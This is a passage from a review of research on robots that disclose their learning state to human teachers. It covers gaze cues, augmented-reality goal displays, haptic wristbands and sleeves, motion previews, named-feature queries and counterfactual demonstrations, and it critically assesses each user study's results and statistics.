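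The biased learner benefited because its teachers gave more examples of the rule it had wrong. Teachers of the learner without a shape feature made the same change, but it did harm. They kept demonstrating the outer-ring rule until they realised that the learner could not learn it. Without shape, the learner saw only objects going into bins that were not the nearest, so these examples probably weakened what it had learned about the inner ring. As with the carpool lane in the driving simulation by Kamalaruban and colleagues, the teachers had correctly identified the failure but could not fix it with more examples. At the end, they had a more accurate idea of what the learner could do, but they were less willing to teach it again.

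In this study, the signal made teachers' beliefs about one learner more accurate and improved their teaching of the other. Teachers of the unbiased learner judged it more accurately with the signal but taught it no better, perhaps because it could already learn both rules from the examples they would have given anyway. Teachers of the biased learner taught it better with the signal, but their ratings of it were not significantly more accurate. They gave those ratings at the end of teaching, so the ratings could have missed an improvement in their beliefs while they were still choosing examples.

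Everyone taught without the signal first, so practice may have improved the second session. Huang and colleagues chose this order because people who saw the signal first could have learned how the robot worked and used that knowledge in the session without it. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the results, since teachers of the other learners had the same practice and those learners did not become more accurate. The accuracy results may be less statistically significant than reported, however. The test used far more data points than there were people, so it seems to have treated the many measurements from each person as separate observations.

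Showing confidence through speed added little. Another group of participants taught a learner that always moved at the same speed. They chose similar examples, gave about as many, and their learner became about as accurate. They tended to overestimate how well it knew the outer-ring rule, possibly because they assumed it was equally confident in every prediction. But they found it easier to know when to stop and were happier to teach the learner again, which the researchers attribute to the simpler signal.

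### The PR2 study

For the in-person study, Huang and colleagues replaced the talking avatar with a PR2, a two-armed research robot that silently turned its head. Seventeen students taught it the same task with real objects and bins. The robot always started with a bias towards the nearest bin, because the signal had helped most when the learner had that bias. Each student taught it first without the gaze signal and then with it, and was told that the robot had been reset in between.

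The 17 participants were not told what the robot's gaze meant, to test whether they would work it out. Nine did. The other eight thought the robot was looking at the place the object had come from or acknowledging the lesson. When the robot looked down at the bin in front of it, the movement resembled a nod.

The nine teachers who understood the robot's gaze taught better with it. They gave a larger share of their examples from the outer ring (p < 0.02), and the robot became more accurate (p = 0.01). Their estimates of how well the robot had learned the inner-ring rule also improved (p = 0.0035), but their estimates for the outer-ring rule did not improve significantly. Without the signal, they had not fully recognised that the robot had already learned the inner-ring rule. Once they could see that it had, they used fewer of their examples on that rule, as a more accurate mental model should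 lead teachers to do.

The eight participants who misunderstood the gaze showed none of these improvements, but they still said that the signal made it easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching. A misread signal can therefore make people more confident without making them better informed. The signal did not change the number of examples either group gave, and almost nobody noticed that the robot turned its head at different speeds.

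Huang and colleagues conclude that the signal works better when people know what to expect from it. They did not test this directly, since no group in the PR2 study received an explanation of it. They infer it from the difference between the students who worked out the signal's meaning and those who did not, and from the clearer results online, where the learner stated its prediction. However, the students who worked it out may have been more attentive, and so more likely to improve in a second session even without a signal. The researchers describe the results from this small group of students as trends.

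There is still good reason to expect an explanation to help. Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the robot has learned the shape rule, and then sees it look towards a bin with the wrong shape. A teacher who knows that the gaze is a prediction might expect this from one in 20 robots that have learned the rule and three in four that haven't, so their estimate falls to about 6 percent. A teacher who thinks the robot is checking where the object came from has no reason to change their estimate, and one who mistakes the movement for a nod may raise it. Only the teacher who knows the gaze is a prediction has a reason to demonstrate the shape rule again.

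The gaze of Sophie and iCub may have been easier to interpret because they went on to act. When iCub looked at a ball and then pointed to it, the pointing showed what the look had meant. The PR2 looked at a bin and then the teacher moved the object, often to a different bin, so the teacher could easily mistake a wrong prediction for an idle glance. Huang and colleagues suggest explaining the gaze to users or making it more like a person's.

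Explaining the robot's gaze helps only if the gaze depends on the robot's estimate. In the studies of scripted robots that Dallas and colleagues reviewed, teachers exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing even though the robots were not learning.

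## Displaying the robot's inferred goal and prompting the teacher

A robot's gaze can show its best guess at the goal, but it reveals little about how likely the alternatives are, and a teacher who has looked away misses it. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) address both problems in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*. Their system uses a headset to display every goal the robot still rates as likely, and a wristband that vibrates when the robot needs help choosing between them.

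In the main example, a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm that is putting a coffee cup on one of two shelves. The robot has the possible locations for the cup in advance, but not the one the person wants. The person and the robot share control of the arm, which roboticists call shared autonomy. In the study, each movement was 60 percent the person's input and 40 percent the robot's own. Every touch of the joystick both moves the arm and teaches the robot.

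### From joystick input to displayed paths

The robot gives each goal a probability and updates it after every input, using the noisily rational model:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × (value of the person's input − value of the best input for that goal))

An input has a higher value the closer it brings the arm to the goal. If the person steers straight for the lower shelf, the input is the best possible one for that goal but not for the upper shelf, so the lower shelf becomes more probable. The robot excludes its own share of the movement from the calculation, because otherwise its assistance would count as evidence that its guess was correct.

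The headset, a Microsoft HoloLens, then draws a path from the gripper to each goal. Each path is a row of spheres, with arrows that show the angle at which the robot would hold the cup. As a goal becomes more probable, its path changes from dull grey to bright orange, and paths to goals that the robot has ruled out disappear. A person who sees two equally bright paths, one to each shelf, can tell that the robot has inferred that the cup belongs on a shelf but not which one. Without the display, they might waste corrections teaching it to approach the shelves.

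### When the wristband signals

A display of this kind only helps someone who is looking at the robot. The wristband is for the moments when they aren't, and the robot decides when to use it by calculating how much it would lose by carrying on without help:

expected loss = sum over all goals of probability × (value of the best action for that goal − value of the robot's planned action)

A robot that is undecided between two shelves heads for the point midway between them. From far away, this is a good start towards either shelf, but from close up it is a poor move for both. Suppose the shelves are 30 cm apart, and the arm approaches at the height of the midpoint in steps of 1 cm. With value measured as minus the squared distance to the goal, as in the study, the expected loss grows as follows:

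| Distance to the shelves | Loss if the robot is undecided | Loss if it is 90% sure of the lower shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 112 cm | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 36 cm | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| 20 cm | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| 8 cm | 18.0 | 5.2 |

The wristband signals when the loss passes a threshold the designers choose. With a threshold of 8, the undecided robot would prompt the person about 26 cm from the shelves, and the robot that is 90 percent sure never would.

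The robot also works out which direction of input would give it the most information. The two shelves differ only in height, so only a push up or down would help it choose between them. The wristband therefore squeezes the person's wrist and vibrates alternately at the top and bottom. This signals that they should move the arm up or down, but they have to decide which.

### The ten-person study

Ten people used the system under four conditions: the headset alone, the wristband alone, both together, and an ordinary screen that listed the robot's probabilities and printed a text alert when the robot needed help. In each condition they taught the robot to put a cup on a shelf, avoid an obstacle and put a bottle of glue in the right place. They then repeated the glue task with a robot that, halfway through, lost what it had learned. Throughout, they also tried to keep a mouse pointer on a moving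 target, on a screen placed so that they could not watch it and the robot at once.

Mullen and colleagues measured how long each person used the joystick, and calculated:

teaching efficiency = final probability of the true goal / time spent teaching

With the headset and wristband together, people spent less time teaching and taught more efficiently than in any other condition (p < .01). Over the four tasks, teaching time with the headset did not differ significantly from that with the screen (p = .55) or the wristband (p = .93), although the researchers had expected the headset alone to keep teaching time shortest by letting people see when the robot had understood. Game scores were higher with the wristband than without it (p < .01), and adding the headset made no significant further difference (p = .65).

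The two devices plausibly complemented each other. The wristband let people ignore the robot until it needed them, and the headset then showed them when they could go back to the game. The gain in efficiency adds little to the gain in time, because efficiency is the robot's certainty divided by time. As with Sena and Howard's measure, a teacher can score higher by stopping early. Reaching 60 percent certainty after 5 seconds (0.12 per second) scores higher than reaching 95 percent after 10 (0.095). Mullen and colleagues do not report the final probabilities separately, so the robots may have ended up no more certain of the goal with the combined system than with the screen.

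Every condition also gave the teacher some signal, so the study compares forms of disclosure and cannot show how people would have taught a robot that revealed nothing. It also does not show that better teaching came from more accurate beliefs about the robot. Someone with no idea what the robot had learned could still wait for the wristband to vibrate at the top and bottom, then push the arm towards the shelf they wanted. That correction would be well timed and informative, but the robot's signal would have determined when the person made it and what it addressed.

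Some participants found the headset uncomfortable, which may have worsened its results. Because the screen did about as well as the headset, the researchers suggest that a well-placed screen and a wristband might be enough.

### Comparisons with a robot that shows nothing

*Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the same laboratory at Virginia Tech, includes the missing control. People guided a robot to one of three objects. They saw the robot's probabilities as percentages in half of the trials and had to judge its goal from its movement in the rest. Twenty-five people took part online, where they watched the start of an animated movement and chose whether to steer the arm or let it continue. Ten more steered a real arm with a gamepad.

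People intervened less when they could see the probabilities, both online and in person (p < 0.005 in each case). Every trial with the real arm continued until the arm reached the right object, so the robot didn't need the inputs that people withheld. This is direct evidence that showing the probabilities reduces redundant corrections. The in-person result is probably less certain than its p-value suggests, because the test treats three set-ups from each of ten people as 30 independent comparisons.

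Hoegerman and colleagues also conclude that people who saw the probabilities were more likely to intervene when the robot was wrong. Their published comparisons cover total input, which fell, but do not separate the trials in which the robot had the wrong goal. The evidence for fewer needless corrections is therefore stronger than the evidence for fewer missed corrections.

Disclosure also changes what a correction means. If a person can see that the robot already favours the fork, they have no reason to keep steering towards it. Hoegerman and colleagues built this into the robot's model of the person by making effort count for more when the robot has already displayed the right goal:

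cost of an input = change in distance to the goal + displayed probability of the goal × size of the input

Suppose a fork and a spoon lie side by side, and the robot displays 80 percent for the fork and 20 percent for the spoon. The person makes an input of size 1 that brings the arm 0.8 closer to both. Distance alone can't show which one they want. The new formula assigns the input a cost of 0 if they want the fork and −0.6 if they want the spoon. With β at 1, the probability of the spoon rises from 20 to 31 percent, because a person who wanted the fork would probably have let go.

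Twelve people tried this version on three kitchen tasks and needed significantly fewer inputs in each. The new robot also took more control whenever the person released the joystick, which alone would reduce the number of inputs. The study does not show how much of the improvement came from interpreting the inputs differently.

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* concludes that disclosure can improve teaching, but it supports this with examples and doesn't count how often teaching improved and how often it didn't. The clearest evidence that a display changes what people teach comes from an experiment in the same paper, in which 12 people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair. The robot started with too few examples to do it correctly, and people could stop it at any time and guide it to the right place.

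In one condition, people saw only the robot's movements. In another, a screen also showed where the robot was heading, with a green sphere if the robot was confident and a red one if it wasn't. In the third, a headset showed the same spheres in the room itself, and a wristband squeezed when the robot approached a place it was unsure about.

| | Movement only | Screen | Headset and wristband |
|---|---|---|---|
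| Teacher misread which chair leg the robot was working on | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Robot's error after teaching | Highest | Lower (p < .05) | Lowest (p < .001) |

The p-values compare each display with movement alone. In one case, the robot was reaching for the leftmost leg, and the person "corrected" it by guiding it to the rightmost one. Such a correction can do lasting damage because this robot learned by minimising the squared distance between its own actions and the ones people showed it. If people show it a target at 0 cm in one lesson and at 40 cm in another, in the same situation, the total squared distance is smallest at 20 cm, where there is no leg.

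The displays prevented these mix-ups, and the robot learned more accurately. The headset and wristband also led to a smaller error than the screen did (p < .001). Teachers in both conditions always worked on the correct leg, so knowing which leg the robot was targeting cannot explain that difference. Teachers may have placed the legs more precisely when they saw the robot's target in the room than when they had to translate it from a flat picture.

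People in this experiment misread the robot's immediate aim, which is only part of what a teacher needs to know. The displays also showed the robot's confidence, but no condition showed the aim alone, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the confidence signal helped.

### Signals under the teacher's hands

People who teach a robot arm by guiding it with their hands have to look away from the work to read a screen. In *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning*, Alvarez Valdivia, Shailly and colleagues (2021) wrapped the arm in a sleeve of plastic pouches that inflate when the robot's uncertainty is high and deflate when it is low. The robot measures this uncertainty by training several models on the same demonstrations and comparing how much their outputs differ. In a separate test with the sleeve on a fixed pipe, people could feel a pressure difference of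 about 11 percent on average, though the least sensitive person needed about 22 percent.

The researchers trained a robot on three tidying tasks but left out either the first or the last part of each. Ten people guided the arm through the whole task while it signalled its uncertainty, then gave a second demonstration of only the part they thought it had missed. They did this with the sleeve, an inflatable pad on the table, and a screen that showed the uncertainty as a percentage.

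| Second demonstration | Sleeve compared with pad | Sleeve compared with screen |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Shorter (p < .05) | Shorter (p < .05) |
| Share spent on the part the robot had missed | Higher (p < .05) | No significant difference (p = .287) |
| Reduction in the robot's uncertainty | Larger (p < .05) | Larger (p < .05) |

People identified the missing part about as well from the screen as from the sleeve, but the robot learned more with the sleeve. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the movement. People using the screen kept pausing to check it, and the pauses became part of the demonstration. As with the chair, two displays could inform teachers equally well about what to teach but still lead to corrections of different quality. The time measure also favours every display because it leaves out the first demonstration, when people were searching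 for the missing part.

Some participants found it hard to accept what the signal meant. One had assumed that a robot would always know how to start, and asked, "How can a robot be confused at the beginning?" A teacher with this belief might feel the sleeve inflate at the start of the task and attribute it to something other than the robot's confusion. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption may have affected their results.

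A robot may also need to show which feature it is unsure about. In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022), Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues gave a robot arm three signals, one each for its distance from the table's edge, its height and its angle. Twelve people guided the arm through a mock welding task in which each third of the path required attention to a different feature. They could read the signals on a screen, from groups of three rings wherever they might hold the arm, or from rings at three places along the arm, one for each feature.

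In a preliminary test on stationary tubes, people identified the right signal more often when the rings were far apart (96 percent) than when they were grouped (93 percent). During teaching, however, people had to keep moving their hands to feel all three separated rings, and their demonstrations improved less than with the grouped rings (p < .01). The grouped rings and the screen led to similar improvement (p = .769), but people finished sooner with the rings (p < .05). Eight of the 12 people liked the grouped rings best, and four preferred the screen.

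The study measured improvement against a demonstration that each person gave first, without any signal. Practice could therefore explain part of the improvement, but not the differences between displays, because their order varied. The signals also worked much like Mullen and colleagues' wristband. They showed which feature to attend to at each moment, and a person could follow them without forming any view of what the robot had learned.

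Researchers can test whether prompts leave teachers with a better understanding by removing the prompts. In the user study for *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), people choose ten demonstrations before the robot gives any guidance. After a period of guidance, they choose ten more without it, then teach a similar task for which the robot gave no guidance. Teachers who had only been following prompts should do no better in these later stages than ordinary practice would explain.

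Losey, who worked on both the headset and the sleeve, has since argued that robot-mounted displays are better suited to teaching than wearable ones. He also reports an analysis showing that disclosure isn't worth the effort of designing and interpreting it when it could hardly improve performance or when the person struggles to understand it.

### Previewing the next movement

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a headset to show people a robot's mistake before it happens. The headset draws the next 1.5 seconds of the gripper's planned movement in the room and refreshes it every half second. In one task, where the robot has to put a carrot in a pot, the preview might show the gripper going to the pot before picking up the carrot. The person can then take over before the gripper sets off.

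The preview stays on while the person is in control, so they can watch the robot's plan change and let go when it looks right. The robot treats the plans it displayed during the takeover as rejected and the last one before release as accepted. Treating a lack of intervention as approval is better justified here than in algorithms that learn from any period without intervention, because the person has had a chance to see the plan, but it still assumes they looked.

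After five episodes of correction in each condition, robots taught this way succeeded more often than robots taught with HG-DAgger, a standard method in which people watch the robot and take over when they see a problem. Across tasks such as folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer, average success was 70.3 percent with the new method and 44.0 percent with HG-DAgger for one type of robot controller, and 76.9 and 57.8 percent for another. Only the new method also learns from the rejected plans, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the preview.

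A second result from Jiang and colleagues is more directly about the quality of the corrections. People who react to a mistake have to undo it first, and the robot learns the undoing along with the task. It may then back away from an object and try again when nothing has gone wrong. The robot made about a tenth as many of these unnecessary recoveries when it had learned from corrections made before a mistake happened.

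Like the sorting robot's predictions, a preview can be right for the wrong reason. An arm that has not learned to avoid laptops might still happen to plan a wide path around one. The teacher would then accept the plan, and would discover the problem only when the laptop was somewhere else.

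## Naming the feature the robot has not learned

A teacher who watches a preview cannot be sure why the arm is about to swing wide of the laptop. If the robot reports that it hasn't learned how to handle the distance to the laptop, the teacher knows what to demonstrate, even when the next movement looks fine. But the robot has to identify that feature mainly from the same teaching that left it unclear. Merker and colleagues built a system to do this, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), and tested it with people who taught a real robot arm.

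### Unimportant or neglected

When the distance to the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about that distance or was distracted, and more demonstrations given in the same way won't help. Many learning methods assume the person doesn't care, and give a low weight to any feature that varies a lot. If the person was only distracted, that assumption puts the laptop at risk.

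People may neglect a feature because they can't attend to everything at once, or because the arm is awkward to guide. Sometimes the cause is the setting, for example when the object to avoid sits at the edge of the table, where few paths go anyway.

Features that people don't care about, such as the distance to an apple on the same table, also vary, so variation alone does not identify neglect. ASQ therefore first asks a language model, GPT-5.2, whether a typical person would expect a clearly bad outcome if the robot ignored a given feature. The model must leave the feature out if the answer is unclear. In the test scene, it should keep the laptop, the person, the height above the table and the angle of the cup, and drop the apple, bowl, fork and marker.

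This filter relies on what a typical person wants, which may not be what this teacher wants. The robot might ask about a broken laptop that its owner is about to throw away, and never ask about a bowl of soup that someone wants it to avoid. Merker and colleagues suggest that a later version could ask whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations.

*Masked IRL* (2025) makes more use of what the teacher says by pairing each demonstration with an instruction in words. A language model marks the parts of the scene that are irrelevant to the instruction, and the reward function is trained to ignore them. When the instruction is ambiguous, the language model uses the demonstration to interpret it.

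### Detecting neglect from variation

ASQ relies on the idea that a person who is controlling a feature will keep it near the same value each time. It measures the spread of each feature across the demonstrations by its variance:

variance = sum of squared differences from the average / (number of demonstrations − 1)

Here is an example with five demonstrations:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Variance |
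|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop distance | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.025 |
| Cup tilt | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.00025 |

The variance for the laptop is 100 times larger, but that means little by itself because distance and tilt have different scales. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate demonstrators for every possible combination of features a person might care about. From these simulations, they learn how much each feature typically varies when demonstrators attend to it and when they ignore it.

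ASQ then compares every possible set of neglected features. Say that the laptop's variance is eight times as likely from someone who ignores the laptop as from someone who attends to it, and that the tilt's variance is five times as likely from someone who attends to tilt. If all four sets were equally probable at the start, the result is:

| What the person neglected | Relative likelihood | Probability |
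|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 × 5 = 5 | 9% |
| Laptop distance | 8 × 5 = 40 | 74% |
| Cup tilt | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2% |
| Both | 8 × 1 = 8 | 15% |

The robot picks the most probable set, so it asks about the laptop. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight, which is another reason to filter out the apple and the fork first.

The multiplication assumes that each feature's variance is separate evidence, but features are often linked. An arm that swings away from a laptop may also swing towards the person sitting behind it. ASQ would probably also overlook a feature that the demonstrations never tested. If the laptop stood in a far corner throughout, its distance from the arm might hardly vary, and that would look like careful control. Merker and colleagues count such gaps among the causes of underspecification, but a test for high variance is poorly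 suited to finding them.

### Trusting each demonstration for different features

After picking a feature, the robot names it in a template sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations that deal with that feature.

The robot now has two sets of demonstrations. The person was watching the cup in the first set and the laptop in the second. ASQ assumes that the person's true weights are the same in both sets, but it gives each feature its own β, the reliability in the noisily rational model, in each set. In the first set, β is low for the laptop and high for every other feature, and in the second it is the reverse.

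The learning method looks for weights that would produce, on average, the same feature values as the demonstrations. Suppose the person gives ten demonstrations, hears the sentence and gives three more, keeping well clear of the laptop but letting the cup tip:

| Average | Laptop distance | Cup tilt |
|---|---|---|
| First ten demonstrations | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Three later demonstrations | 0.60 | 0.30 |
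| All 13, trusted equally | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Each set trusted only for what the person attended to | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The robot learns a little about the laptop with equal trust, but loses some of what it had learned about the cup. With feature-by-feature trust, it takes the laptop distance from the later demonstrations and the tilt from the first ten. In the last row, the low β is assumed to be zero. Merker and colleagues chose the actual β values by tuning them on simulated teachers.

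This protects the robot from a side effect of its request, since a teacher who concentrates on one feature is likely to take less care over the others. It also makes a wrong diagnosis more harmful. A robot that mistakenly asked about tilt would discount ten good demonstrations of tilt and then discount whatever later demonstrations showed about the laptop.

### Simulated teachers

Merker and colleagues first tested ASQ on a simulated arm carrying coffee. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four relevant features, then up to five more about whichever features the robot named. To score the robot, the researchers averaged the true reward of the 20 test paths it rated highest and scaled that average by the range of true rewards across all the test paths.

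ASQ did better than robots that asked about random features, whichever single feature the teacher had neglected. It also came close to a robot that knew the right feature. The advantage was clear for the cup's angle and for the distances to the laptop and the person. For height above the table, the robot's score was high from the start, probably because paths that are good in the other three respects often stay low anyway. When the teacher had neglected two features, the size of the advantage depended on which two. ASQ kept its advantage when the apple, bowl, fork and marker were added as distractions.

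The simulated teacher ignored every feature that the robot had not named. The researchers consider this assumption harsh, since a real person would still try not to spill the coffee. But the simulation was also generous, because its teacher always understood the request and knew how to demonstrate the feature.

### Twelve people and a real arm

In the user study, 12 people guided a Franka arm by hand. The experimenters told them that the robot was "bad at this task" and listed all four aims: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from the laptop and away from people. The robot always started learning from the same fixed set of demonstrations, so the gaps participants filled did not come from their own teaching.

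Each person taught the robot in three ways, and the order varied between people:

- With no guidance, the robot only asked them to show it how to move the mug to the edge of the table.
- With a replay, the robot first carried the mug as it currently thought best, then asked for a demonstration.
- With an explanation, the robot named the feature it was uncertain about and asked for a demonstration that focused on it.

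In each condition, people practised with the cup's angle as the missing feature. They then gave three demonstrations to a robot that had not learned about the distance to people, and three to one that had not learned about the laptop. They also reported which features they had emphasised in each task.

| | No guidance | Replay | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
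| Tasks where people emphasised only the missing feature | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Emphasised the missing feature and others | 20 of 24 | 14 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Emphasised only other features | 4 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The explanation led to a better change in reward than either alternative (p < .001 for each), and the replay was no better than no guidance (p = .966). The gain was only about 2 percent of the range between the best and worst test paths. Without an explanation, the extra demonstrations left the robot slightly worse than before.

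The replay seems to have directed some people to the wrong problem. In 9 of the 24 tasks they emphasised only features other than the missing one, compared with 4 when they had no guidance. These counts from Merker and colleagues are small and rely on self-reports. The mistake is understandable, because a single path reflects all the robot's weights at once. If the arm passes a little high, a little tilted and a little close to the laptop, the viewer has to guess which of the three is the real problem, and may choose the most noticeable.

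Even so, equal numbers of people preferred the replay and the explanation. Some who preferred the replay liked having a concrete movement to repair, and one said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". People who preferred the explanation liked knowing where to direct their effort. One of the two who preferred no guidance said that knowing what confused the robot made them "think a bit more" about how to convey the correction.

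Neither workload (p = .480) nor the time each demonstration took differed significantly between the conditions. The researchers had expected the explanation to reduce workload, but people in every condition had to guide the same arm through the same task the same number of times. A good explanation might let a teacher give fewer demonstrations, but this study could not test that because it fixed the number.

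### How much the weighting contributed

The main comparison changed both whether the robot gave an explanation and how it learned from the demonstrations. After an explanation, the robot decided how much to trust a demonstration separately for each feature, while in the other two conditions it trusted all features equally. Merker and colleagues had a good reason for this, since the robot can reasonably assume that the teacher was attending to a feature only after naming it. The comparison is therefore a fair test of the complete systems, but it doesn't show that people demonstrated the task better after an explanation.

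The researchers checked this by reanalysing the same demonstrations. When the robot trusted the explanation demonstrations equally, the reward changed by −0.017 instead of +0.021, almost exactly the same result as for no guidance and for the replay. When they applied feature-by-feature trust to all three conditions, the explanation still did best, but none of the differences was significant (all p ≥ .183). With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, much of the gain evidently came from the robot having information about what its teacher was attending to.

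Separate evidence suggests that the explanation changed the demonstrations. Participants' average values for the features the robot had not named varied more. When the robot named the distance to people, for example, the standard deviation of the laptop distance was 3.4 times as large as with no guidance, and that of the cup's angle was 1.9 times as large. We would expect this if people controlled the other features less carefully, as the weighting assumes. It also helps explain why the weighting mattered so much, since without it the robot would have learned from the carelessness too.

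The named feature itself barely improved. When the feature was distance to people, its average was 0.418 after an explanation and 0.412 with no guidance (higher is better). When it was distance to the laptop, the averages were 0.380 and 0.378. But participants differed much more after an explanation, with a standard deviation of 0.099 for distance to people, compared with 0.022 with no guidance.

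Merker and colleagues trace this to the wording. Some people took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer than they otherwise would have, while others took it as a request to keep as far away as possible. Both groups knew which feature the robot had not learned but taught it different things about that feature. The researchers suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

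The study also tested the explanation under easier conditions than a home would present. The robot always named the right feature because the experimenters had chosen which one was missing. Participants had just heard all four aims, so they never had to decide whether they cared about the laptop. As with the vibrating wristband, people could have followed the robot's request without forming any view of what it had learned.

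### Separating the diagnosis from the explanation

When the robot trusts demonstrations feature by feature, it gives less weight to what the first ones implied about the neglected feature and to what the later ones imply about all the other features. It could make the first adjustment without saying anything to the teacher, because it diagnoses the problem before it speaks.

In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested the value of the silent diagnosis separately from that of the explanation. The robot shows the teacher two paths and asks which one they prefer, rather than asking for more demonstrations. It chooses each pair by its expected information gain.

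An ordinary robot of this kind starts from whatever the first demonstrations implied, including the mistaken idea that the laptop hardly matters, and uses its early questions to correct that mistake. The new version starts from an "informed prior". It keeps its estimates for the features the person taught well, discards its estimates for the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Its uncertainty is then mostly about the laptop, so the most informative pairs tend to differ in laptop distance.

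Twelve people answered ten questions about each of two tasks under four conditions, which varied whether the informed prior was used and whether people received an explanation. The explanation included the name of the uncertain feature and a request to focus on it when comparing the paths.

| | Reward compared with neither | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | | 24.7 |
| Informed prior only | Higher (p = .003) | 25.1 |
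| Explanation only | Higher (p = .001) | 17.6 |
| Both | Higher (p < .001) | 17.2 |

The informed prior improved learning even when people heard no explanation, so a robot can benefit from accounting for what its teacher neglected even if it doesn't tell them. The explanation alone helped about as much (p = .976 for the difference), and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = .002). Unlike in the Franka study, the explanation also reduced workload, and it made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand.

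The effect of the explanation still cannot be attributed entirely to the person, because the explanation changes the robot's behavior as well as what the person looks at. In this method, once the robot has asked someone to focus on the laptop, it chooses its questions and interprets the answers on the assumption that the person is responding only about the laptop. The experimenters again gave the robot the correct diagnosis. Every participant's robot also began each task from the same simulated demonstrations, so the results might differ with another starting point.

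In simulations by Merker and colleagues across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the informed prior beat the ordinary method by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. But when the robot wrongly concluded that the teacher had neglected a feature, it discarded a good estimate and did worse until the answers made up for the loss.

A correct explanation can also do harm if the robot keeps repeating it. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, the explanation produced quick early gains, but the robot's performance then declined as it asked more questions. From the answers, the robot learned that distance from the laptop was good, but not how much it mattered compared with keeping the cup level. In this model, the squares of the weights can sum to at most 1. If a long run of answers pushes the laptop weight to 0.9, the tilt weight can have a magnitude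 of at most 0.44, even if the first demonstrations implied a larger one. The robot would then spill a good deal of coffee if doing so kept it away from the laptop.

Some participants noticed the same problem. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another "liked balancing" them. The researchers propose widening the teacher's attention again as the robot learns about the feature, but they have not tested when or how to do this.

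### Showing what would have changed the outcome

In the Franka study, people had to find the fault by watching a replay of a single movement. Faults are easier to find when people see a failed movement beside a successful one, in scenes that differ in only one respect. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to robots that fail in unfamiliar scenes. Its example is a household robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs but crashes when asked for a glass one. The owner might blame the coffee table or the position of the mug.

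The system works in four steps:

1. The person demonstrates once what the robot should have done.
2. The system searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act that way without any new training, such as a ceramic mug in place of the glass one.
3. It shows the person the robot succeeding in the changed scene, which is called a counterfactual demonstration, and asks whether the changed property should matter to the task.
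4. If the person says no, the system makes copies of the demonstration with every version of that property and trains the robot on them.

One answer can replace many demonstrations. Objects in the most complex test environment came in 81 colours, so a person who says that colour is irrelevant does not have to demonstrate the task with each one. Asking about relevance also directly helps distinguish an unimportant feature from a neglected one, whereas ASQ relies on its language model and later demonstrations to do this.

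Peng and colleagues tested the diagnosis with 20 people, who each considered 12 failures in three simulated environments. People identified the cause more accurately when they had seen the counterfactual than when they had seen only the failure (p < .001 in every environment). The difference was largest in the environment with the most shapes and colours to choose from. Peng and colleagues call this a comparison between separate groups, but they describe a procedure in which the same people answered from the failure alone and then again with the counterfactual. If so, some of the improvement may come from seeing each failure a second time.

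In an earlier pilot, five people tried without help to list which properties mattered to a task, and none did better than chance. Two listed too many because they weren't sure how the properties would affect the robot. The other three listed too few because they didn't imagine how the scene might change. For the task of putting an object on a blue pan, for instance, they chose the pan's colour but not its shape, because they assumed the target would be a pan.

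People rejected the change 79 percent of the time when the task depended on the changed property, as when the robot had to go to the blue object and the counterfactual showed it going to a red one. The counterfactuals therefore did not simply lead people to see every change as harmless.

More accurate diagnoses also led to more efficient retraining, but no participant corrected a robot. A program supplied the demonstrations, and the researchers simulated the retraining by choosing the right property as often as participants had identified it. The study is good evidence that a contrast helps people find the cause of a failure, but it does not test whether they would then give better demonstrations.

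### Showing a sample of successes and failures

Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, did measure the teaching that followed. Twenty-six people taught a simulated robot to reach a preferred goal from anywhere on a grid, or a second goal when the preferred one was too far away. They gave five demonstrations per round for up to ten rounds.

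After each round, one group watched the robot make five runs, with successes and failures in about the same proportion as across the whole grid. For example, if the robot would fail from 30 percent of the squares, the group would see two failures (1.5, rounded up). The other group saw no runs until the end. Both groups saw the percentage of squares from which the robot would succeed, but only the first group could see where it went wrong.

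Everyone who watched the runs taught the robot to succeed from every square, and they needed significantly fewer demonstrations than the other group. In the other group, six people used all ten rounds, and four of them still had not taught the robot to succeed from every square. One person in that group saw no change in the percentage and "gave up". Someone who had watched the runs realised that the robot was "not going to learn from one side".

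Gu and colleagues also tested people's mental models, by asking them to predict the robot's next move from five squares and its final destination from five others:

| Correct predictions out of 5 | No runs | Sample runs |
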